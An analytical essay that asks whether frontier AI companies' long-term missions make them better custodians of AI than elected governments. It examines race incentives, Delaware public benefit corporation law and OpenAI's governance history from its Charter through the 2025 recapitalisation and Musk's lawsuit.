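# Whether AI developers' long-term missions make them better custodians of AI than elected governments

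## The claim that AI companies see further ahead than governments

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some frontier developers describe their purpose as broader and longer-term than profit. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restates the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models, describes the company's mission as seeing the world safely through the arrival of transformative AI.

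Critics accuse elected governments of electoral short-termism, meaning that officials favour policies whose benefits arrive before the next election. Anyone who accepts this criticism, and also believes that AI companies take a longer view, may conclude that the companies would make better custodians of AI. A custodian here means whoever decides how to build, release and limit advanced AI on behalf of people who did not make those decisions.

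### The argument for company custodianship

The case begins with the incentives of elected officials, who face voters in two or four years and so gain from results that voters can see by then. Studies of voters and disaster spending support this. Precautions against an AI catastrophe can immediately slow products, annoy investors and perhaps give up a lead over another country, but the catastrophe they prevent, if they work, might not have happened until years later, under another government. The largest gains from AI may also depend on research that finishes after today's ministers have left office. Companies don't face elections, and their founders can pick investors who accept a long wait, write a purpose into the founding documents, and hire people who join because of that purpose.

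AI companies also understand the technology, which most legislators do not. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument in a television interview in May 2023. Futurism quoted him as saying he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" and saw "no one in the government who could get it right". Instead of early regulation, he wanted the leading companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom, according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023).

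Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence with two co-founders in June 2024 to take a longer view. The company's single goal is to safely develop AI that is smarter than humans. Its founders promised that their business model would keep this work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. The promise implies that these pressures affect organisations without such insulation.

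Anthropic's version is the most carefully stated. Askell and colleagues call the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. This compares careful companies with careless ones, not companies with governments. Someone could accept the bet and still think that a legislature should set the limits for every company. The bet supports company custodianship only with the added premise that governments cannot or will not set good limits. Schmidt argued for that premise, and the charge of electoral short-termism supports it.

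The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI mostly refuse to conclude that AI companies should make the key decisions themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one" (Rogelberg, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, 2026). In a January 2026 essay, he ranked AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A month later he told a podcast that power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Altman wrote in April 2026 that key decisions about AI should be settled by democratic processes and not "just made by AI labs". Even Schmidt had moved towards this view by December 2024, when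 he said technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions" (Fortune, 2024).

These statements are easy to make, so how much weight they deserve is debatable. The Decoder noted that Altman's principles contrast control by a few companies with AI access for everybody, and leave out the obvious third arrangement, a market of many competing providers. Under Altman's framing, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still count as promoting decentralisation. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic has at least spent money in support of Amodei's view, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety and regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw Anthropic's warnings as an attempt to frighten legislators into rules that would put an end to openly available models. Whatever their motives, the people best placed to claim custodianship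 have said in public that they should not have it alone, so the case for developers as better custodians has to be made without their endorsement.

### Distant dates, lasting stakes and patience

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "long-term", which has at least three meanings. It can refer to consequences that arrive decades from now. It can refer to consequences so large and so hard to undo that they matter for a very long time, whenever they begin. It can also refer to patience, the willingness to give up money, a lead or votes today for a later good, despite pressure not to.

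Concern for lasting stakes, planning for distant dates and patience can easily occur separately. An engineer who fears that next month's model could do irreversible damage is thinking about lasting stakes but a near date. A fund that buys forty-year bonds deals in distant dates but may need hardly any patience, because nobody is pressing it to sell. Custodianship depends on a decision-maker's time horizon, meaning how far in the future the consequences that change its choices lie. Conduct under pressure is better evidence of that horizon than a mission statement, which reveals little about it.

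The developers' missions emphasise high stakes, but the dates they forecast are surprisingly close. Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be "only a couple of years away", and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. Amodei wrote in June 2025 that AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years. The American president elected in November 2024 serves until January 2029, so both forecasts fall within his term. Even if they slipped by four years, they would fall within the next presidential term.

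This weakens the argument somewhat. If the developers are right about dates, the officials who would be blamed for a disaster are those now in office or their immediate successors, so electoral short-termism gives them less of an excuse. It still gives them some, because members of the House of Representatives face voters every two years and any official can gamble that the trouble will start after the next election. If the developers are wrong and the great changes are decades away, the complaint against governments regains its force, but the companies have then misjudged the future they are supposed to see more clearly. The forecasts warrant some caution in either case. Altman made his while OpenAI was advancing a funding round, as the same magazine's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) points out, and a company raising money benefits from predicting a near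 date.

### What shortens each side's horizon

Elections shorten a government's horizon visibly and on known dates. The pressures that shorten a company's horizon are more scattered. Product deadlines come every few months, and competition from rivals is constant. Frontier models cost so much that developers need outside money before their sales can pay for the work; Altman describes OpenAI as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. Such a company has to persuade investors again at each funding round, usually by showing growth. Once its shares trade on a stock exchange, it also has to report earnings every quarter.

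People inside the companies say they face short-term pressure. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes the pressure harder to bear. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Rogelberg quotes both. Askell and colleagues concede that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition and lack of time shape what Anthropic does. So the developers claim at most to resist short-term pressure better than others would.

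There is good evidence that financial markets can shorten managers' horizons, though it predates the AI industry. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 in depth. Most managers said they would avoid a project with a positive net present value, one whose expected returns in today's money exceed its cost, if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecasts for the current quarter. In addition, 78% would sacrifice economic value to keep earnings smooth. The executives described changes to the business itself, rather than the accounting tricks the researchers had expected.

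The 78% probably measures executives' stated willingness to make the sacrifice. The published article describes them as admitting to it, but the 2004 working paper, by the same three researchers, describes them as people who would make it. The figure also comes from chief financial officers, whose job is to worry about earnings, and the survey included none of today's AI developers.

Later work disputes the larger conclusion that companies in general are short-sighted. The economist Steven Kaplan, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), observed that critics had been making this charge for decades. Chronic underinvestment should have reduced profits by then, but they were near record highs. The legal scholar Mark Roe, in *Missing the Target* (2022), argued that the evidence of economy-wide harm from stock-market short-termism is weak, and noted that spending on research and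 development had been rising. The AI industry seems to support their view, since investors who pay for computing power that a company's revenue cannot yet cover are looking beyond the current quarter.

Still, those investors are waiting for profit. Investors can be willing to wait ten years for a return but have little patience for a safety test that delays a product and never earns anything. Only patience with such tests matters for the custodianship argument, and neither the survey nor its critics measured it.

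### A worked comparison of horizons

An invented example shows how elections and competition could compare. A government that has just won an election serves four-year terms and has a 60% chance of winning each later election. A company at the frontier has an 80% chance each year of staying there for another year. Both are considering a precaution that requires a sacrifice now and brings a benefit in year 6.

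Suppose the government and the company each weight the benefit by their chance of still being in place when the benefit arrives. The government has to survive one election before year 6, so it gives the benefit a weight of 0.6. The company has to survive six separate years, so its weight is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. With these numbers, the government gives the future benefit more than twice as much weight as the company does.

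| Benefit arrives in | Government, 60% per election | Company, 80% per year | Company, 95% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Year 6 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Year 10 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The last column shows how easily the result can be reversed. A company whose yearly chance of staying at the frontier is about 92% or higher gives the year-6 benefit at least as much weight as the government does. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and it may well exceed 92% for a rich, established developer. The government's weight also depends on how much of its term is left. With one year left, it has to win two elections to still be in office in year 6, and the weight it gives the benefit falls to 0.36. A president who can't legally run again would give zero weight to anything after leaving office, unless he cares about his party or his reputation.

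The calculation also assumes that the odds are independent from one period to the next, that the benefit is the same size for both sides, and that neither side discounts the future for any other reason. These simplifications could be fixed. The assumption that each side cares only about benefits it will be around to collect is more serious, because having a mission means caring about the other benefits too. A company that truly wants AI to go well for humanity should give the year-6 benefit its full weight of 1 even if a rival ends up delivering it, and so should an official who cares about the country. The example shows the direction of each side's incentives, which a sincere mission or sense of public duty is supposed to counteract.

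The precaution may also lower the company's odds of survival. If it sets the company back enough to cut its yearly chance of survival from 80% to 70%, the weight on year 6 drops from 0.26 to 0.12.

### Why patience does not end a race

That last effect is race pressure, the incentive to cut precautions because a rival may otherwise get ahead. A payoff table for two companies, A and B, makes this incentive precise. Each company can restrain itself or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

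| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A defender of the companies could reasonably reply that they face each other repeatedly, and that patient companies can keep a bargain that impatient ones would break. Suppose the two companies make this choice every year and can see what the other did. Each restrains itself until the other races, then races in every later year. Let *d* be the weight a company puts on next year relative to this year. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking the bargain is worth 4 once and then 2 in every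 later year, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Restraint is worth at least as much whenever *d* is 0.5 or more, so in this case even moderately patient companies can keep the bargain.

But the reply depends on the company left behind getting another turn. Many people in the industry suspect that it would not, and that whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI could keep the lead. In that case racing alone yields 4 every year, against 3 for mutual restraint, and the total advantage of racing is 1/(1 − *d*). This advantage grows as the company cares more about the future, from 2 when *d* is 0.5 to 10 when *d* is 0.9.

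Selflessness does not help either, if each company believes that AI is safest in its own hands. If the payoffs measure the good of humanity as each company judges it, A gives a 4 to the world in which it leads carefully and a 1 to the world in which it holds back and B takes over. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed, so both companies race, even though both are sincere. Anthropic's calculated bet has roughly this form. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei has called it an "outrageous lie" that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. The result is the same if he is taken at his word, because a company has reason to race as long as it thinks itself safer than whichever company would lead in its place. A purely greedy company might even be easier to deal with, since somebody could pay it to wait.

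The outcome could change if A came to trust B or if an outsider penalised racing. Trust would raise A's payoff for restraining alone, and once that payoff passed 2, A would restrain even if B raced. Any penalty larger than 1 would make restraint the better choice in both columns. A government is the obvious outsider to impose one, which may be why some people who run AI companies keep asking for regulation. According to Quartz, the thesis of Amodei's January 2026 essay is that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, a company's long-term outlook is worth much more when an outsider sets the same limits for its rivals.

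### What company law adds to a mission

A company can also try to bind itself with a commitment device, a rule or body set up in advance to make a later change of course difficult. The usual one for a business with a mission is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Nearly two dozen such corporations have listed their shares or plan to do so soon, according to the law firm Weil.

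The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the founding certificate to name at least one specific public benefit. It also requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute sets no weights or order of priority, so a board that puts profit first nearly every time may still be balancing them.

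Directors of ordinary Delaware companies must already seek to maximise the company's value over the long term for the stockholders, as *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains. So, at least on paper, the public benefit corporation form changes whose interests count without lengthening the company's horizon.

The difference shows most clearly when control of a company changes hands. Directors of an ordinary corporation must then pursue the highest price they can reasonably get. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held, in its first written decision on the question, that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such obligation. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, which was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders. The deal let the lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly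 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee of directors behind the deal had not properly searched the market for a better one. The court dismissed the claim. Under the statute a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

So far, the law lets an AI developer's board act on its mission but does little to make it do so. The ruling allows directors to turn down the highest offer for the sake of the mission. It also allows them to favour the investors, provided that they have no personal conflict of interest and inform themselves properly. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* never challenged how the committee had weighed the public benefit, and the court left open whether judges might one day review such weighing more strictly.

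Very few people could sue to make the company pursue its public benefit. The public cannot, because under the statute directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can enforce the balancing duty. Rogelberg gives Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 as $380 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth $7.6 billion. If a company is listed on a national exchange, stockholders need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. So although a listing exposes a company to quarterly earnings, it also lets much smaller investors hold the company to its purpose. Stockholders may not know much about how well the company is serving that purpose, because it has to report to them on the public benefit only once every two years. It need not publish the report unless its certificate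 or bylaws require it.

A public benefit corporation's stated purpose is not hard to change. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock to delete or alter it. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status as Welcoming* (2020) explains that an amendment that became law on 16 July 2020 cut this to a simple majority, unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. The old threshold had deterred some companies from becoming public benefit corporations, because investors feared it would limit their exit options, so Delaware removed much of the commitment to make the form more popular.

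Elon Musk founded xAI, a frontier developer, as a public benefit corporation under Nevada law in 2023. In May 2024, while he was fighting OpenAI in court, xAI ended that status without announcing it. The change came to light through state filings, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

### Four questions for any long-term promise

An institution's mission and legal form don't determine how it behaves under pressure, so a comparison of companies and governments has to be based on how each acted on specific promises. The same four questions apply to a company's charter and a government's statute.

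Some promises by AI companies are more precise than others. The promise that "AGI benefits all of humanity" rules out almost nothing that a company might want to do next year, whereas outsiders can tell when a company has broken a promise to stop training at a stated level of risk.

An institution shows patience when it gives up revenue, a lead over a rival, or votes to keep a promise. Keeping a promise that is also good for business or polling does not test its patience.

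A chief executive, a board, a majority of stockholders, a legislature or a court may be able to change a promise. A promise is less binding if one person can rewrite it than if changing it requires the consent of people with other interests.

An institution can be judged by whether it kept its promise, openly revised it, or dropped it, and by the reasons it gave. Open revision is not always a failure, because a rule written in 2018 may be a bad rule in 2026. Altman's principles allow for revision and commit OpenAI to being transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. xAI gave up its public benefit status without telling the public or explaining why.

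## OpenAI's Charter and its nonprofit control, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its first tax filing stated its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Willison, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, 2026). By May 2026 OpenAI was a company valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It has kept the aim of benefiting humanity through each change of legal form, but it no longer has several of the arrangements meant to enforce that aim.

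### The Charter and the capped-profit company

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, with four principles covering the sharing of AGI's benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. In it, OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Humanity can't sue to enforce this duty, so enforcement depended on the nonprofit's board and on the state officials who supervise charities.

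OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that it would need "substantial resources". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise them. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept full control. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

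The most unusual terms concerned AGI. The board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which would end the licences of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The campaign Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee, recalls in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, which left open the possibility of never selling it. Commitment devices tend to come under more strain as the money at stake grows. This one relied on a handful of directors being willing to cut investors off just when their investment became most valuable.

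### The promise to help a rival

In the Charter, OpenAI also worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore makes a promise that seems very rare for a company. If a rival that is both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" is about to reach AGI first, OpenAI will give up the race and help that rival instead.

The promise, if sincere, directly addresses race pressure. A company that would be content to see a careful rival win has less to lose by holding back, and if both companies share that attitude, the race can end.

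The trigger is loosely defined, however. OpenAI wrote that it would work out the specifics case by case, and gave only an example of a typical condition, that the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. If a rival's chance of success is the same each year, it needs to be about 29% a year to reach even odds over two years. At 25% a year, the two-year chance is only about 44%, and OpenAI could go on competing. Nobody can estimate a rival's chances precisely enough to tell 25% from 29%, especially when the rival keeps its best models secret.

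Judging the rival's character is harder still. OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" in the Charter or name a judge, so it makes that decision itself. A company that is losing has a strong motive to find its rival careless. The clause also covers only a project that gets close to AGI "before we do". Two companies equally close to AGI could both keep racing without breaking the promise, even though precautions are most likely to suffer in a close race.

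There is no public record of OpenAI applying the clause. Whether it should has surely become a pressing question, given how soon Altman expects superintelligence. The obvious candidate for assistance is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which describes itself as safety-focused. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of closeness to AGI, and OpenAI may sincerely believe that it is still ahead, or that Anthropic has the wrong values. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how OpenAI would assess this. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any plans for implementing the clause.

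### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board could legally fire anyone who ran OpenAI, whatever the investors thought. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) fired Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no details.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. During the crisis the directors approached Anthropic about a merger, but Amodei turned them down. That is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining forces with a safety-focused rival, though the directors are not known to have invoked the Charter's clause. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley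 and Sutskever left the board.

On one reading, the episode showed that the nonprofit did not really control OpenAI. The directors had the votes to fire Altman, but Microsoft supplied the computers, and employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors lost their seats for doing their job. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took a similar view when he later sued the company. He said he was responding to deceptive conduct that the board had noticed when it fired Altman, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

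The other reading is that the board had a weak case and handled it badly. It hadn't prepared an explanation or won over the staff, and it went through two interim chief executives in three days. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". On this reading, the employees rescued an organisation whose mission they believed in, and a board with a better case could have won.

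A better-prepared board probably would have done better. But the second reading still doesn't show that the structure worked, because a board that can act only when the staff and the largest investor already agree with it has little control. The employees may well have been sincere. Someone whose savings depend on next month's share sale can find the case for the sale persuasive without being greedy. OpenAI had foreseen the problem in the Charter, where it promised to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders", but paying its staff partly in equity gave nearly all of them such a conflict.

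The directors could have refused to back down. Toner reportedly told executives at the time that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The board probably backed down because most of OpenAI's researchers would likely have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would control it.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

Four months earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had made a more measurable promise. It set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and it pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem.

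Those last words made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and its total later grew to 1,000, the promise would still cover only 20 units, or 2% of the new total. It was still a real sacrifice, because frontier developers are always short of computing power.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI could reply that it had pledged the computing power to a research problem, not to one team, and that other groups' safety work should count toward the pledge, but it did not publish figures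 that would have let anyone check.

The promise was more specific than the Charter's clause because it included a number and a purpose. But OpenAI's managers could abandon it without anyone else's consent, and on the available evidence they did so within a year without announcing it.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It had raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Under the proposal, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The proposal left out the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival.

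OpenAI could recapitalize only if two elected officials who supervise charities did not object: Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where it operates, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated. Jennings's review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The same announcement, as carried by WGMD, credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials for OpenAI's 2025 decision to keep the nonprofit above the new company.

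The recapitalisation, in which investors exchanged their old capped claims for ordinary shares, took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the proposal and the outcome comes to roughly this:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
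| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can block releases |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This goes well beyond Delaware's ordinary rule, which only asks directors to balance profit with other interests. On everything else, including lobbying, OpenAI's directors may weigh profit as usual. How much the duty covers therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, and it is unclear whether that includes a decision to give less computing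 power to safety research.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's board. Kolter said the agreements largely confirm powers his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). So the attorneys general added little new power, but they made the existing power harder to remove. The foundation must now warn California of any material change to the committee's authority, whereas previously the board could have weakened the committee without telling anyone.

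The foundation also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes its 26% stake against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares. If new share issues cut its stake to 15%, they would need about 78%.

A bigger weakness is that, with one exception, the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company when the deal closed. Directors who are used to thinking as company directors are unlikely to discipline the company when they act for the foundation. The attorneys general required a second foundation-only director within a year. The OpenAI Foundation has since added a safety researcher to its board and to the committee, but he has only a non-voting seat at the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported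 that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try once, in November 2023, and its failure is stronger evidence for his conclusion than inaction would have been.

Critics also dispute what the foundation received in the restructuring. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and its warrant, a right to receive more shares, takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, an average of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed, which could affect the safety committee's judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the foundation with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need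 to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The largest loss was the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, which the attorneys general did not win back. Microsoft's licences no longer exclude AGI. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* nevertheless described the result as the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring throughout, thought the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal.

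California can also monitor OpenAI under an agreement that neither side can end alone. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission, and it pays for any experts the state hires to review the change.

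Elected officials preserved part of a company's long-term promise after its own leaders had proposed to drop it. This counts against the idea that only companies look far ahead. But Bonta also got something voters could appreciate right away, along with protections whose benefits may never be visible. The agreement opens with several paragraphs on jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's growth in California, and OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters there. More importantly, Bonta and Jennings could secure the protections only because OpenAI had chosen in 2015 to be a charity. They would have had much less to enforce against a developer that had been a business from the start.

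### What the mission still includes

Since directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone, its wording has become more important. OpenAI used six versions in its tax filings for 2016 to 2024. In the filing for 2018 it dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans, and in 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to building it itself. The filings for 2022 and 2023 describe AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 version, which OpenAI filed less than a month after the recapitalisation, is a single sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

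Gioino reports that every earlier filing included the word "safely", but in the texts she and Willison reproduce, it appears only in those two years. Earlier versions do include the phrase "safe AI technology". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the deletion, argued that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI responded that it had changed the wording to serve the same goal.

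Both have a point. The short sentence was not new in 2024, since OpenAI had used it in its Charter since 2018, and an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. But a director who wants to release a risky model can also argue that people would benefit from having it sooner, and the old wording gave that director's opponents text they could cite. The filing also no longer describes OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a claim that had stopped being believable some years earlier.

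### The Charter beside "Our principles"

The attorneys general also kept the Charter in place. An attorney in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". California obtained a fairly modest concession, since the company agreed only to publish the Charter and to describe it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI would have had to write the promise about rivals into the certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding. OpenAI did not do so. Changes to the Charter are also not on the list of events that require 21 days' notice.

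On 26 April 2026, Altman published "Our principles". It doesn't mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's site in late June, so OpenAI now has two sets of principles and no rule about which one prevails.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | "Our principles" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power | Resist it, and have key decisions made democratically |
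| Sharing the benefits | Use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all | Make AI cheap and widely available; governments may need new economic models |
| Whose interests come first | Humanity's, with conflicts of interest kept to a minimum | No equivalent |
| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist it | Expect periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts |
| Safety work | Do the research and spread it across the field | Technical alignment, plus defences across society |
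| Technical leadership | Stay at the cutting edge | No separate principle, but a defence of huge spending on computing |
| Publishing research | Publish most of it for now, less in future | No equivalent |
| Users' freedom | No equivalent | Broad latitude, with constraints relaxed as evidence grows |
| Changing course | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Positions will change, and OpenAI will explain how and why |

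The treatment of rivals has changed most. OpenAI commits in the Charter to stop competing, whereas Altman, in the later document, only expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader in one way, because it includes governments and could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is a forecast that doesn't specify what would trigger such cooperation, and OpenAI could go on competing afterwards.

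Altman argues for adaptability because nobody can plan for a very unpredictable future without updating as they learn, and because OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world than it was. He cites GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI hesitated to release. He writes that the worry was misplaced but led to the strategy of releasing models step by step so that society can adjust. He also imagines periods when OpenAI might have to give users less freedom for the sake of resilience.

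This is a reasonable argument against treating a 2018 text as beyond revision. But caution turned out to be unnecessary with GPT-2, so the example offers little guidance for cases where caution is needed and expensive. Rivals also have little reason to rely on a promise that OpenAI can update whenever circumstances change. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets the whole document partly as a justification of OpenAI's business decisions, such as buying enormous amounts of computing power. By his own standard of openness, Altman should have said whether the promise to assist a rival still stands.

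### Musk's lawsuit and the plan to list shares

Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and asked the court to remove Altman from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it himself.

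After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Before trial, she had refused to end the case on the same ground because Musk offered a timeline that put his claims within the three-year limit, according to the Daily Journal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, as Fortune (2026) reported, though OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that it had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

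A very rich founder with many lawyers therefore failed to get a ruling on whether OpenAI had kept its founding promise. The attorneys general had secured enforceable terms seven months earlier without a trial.

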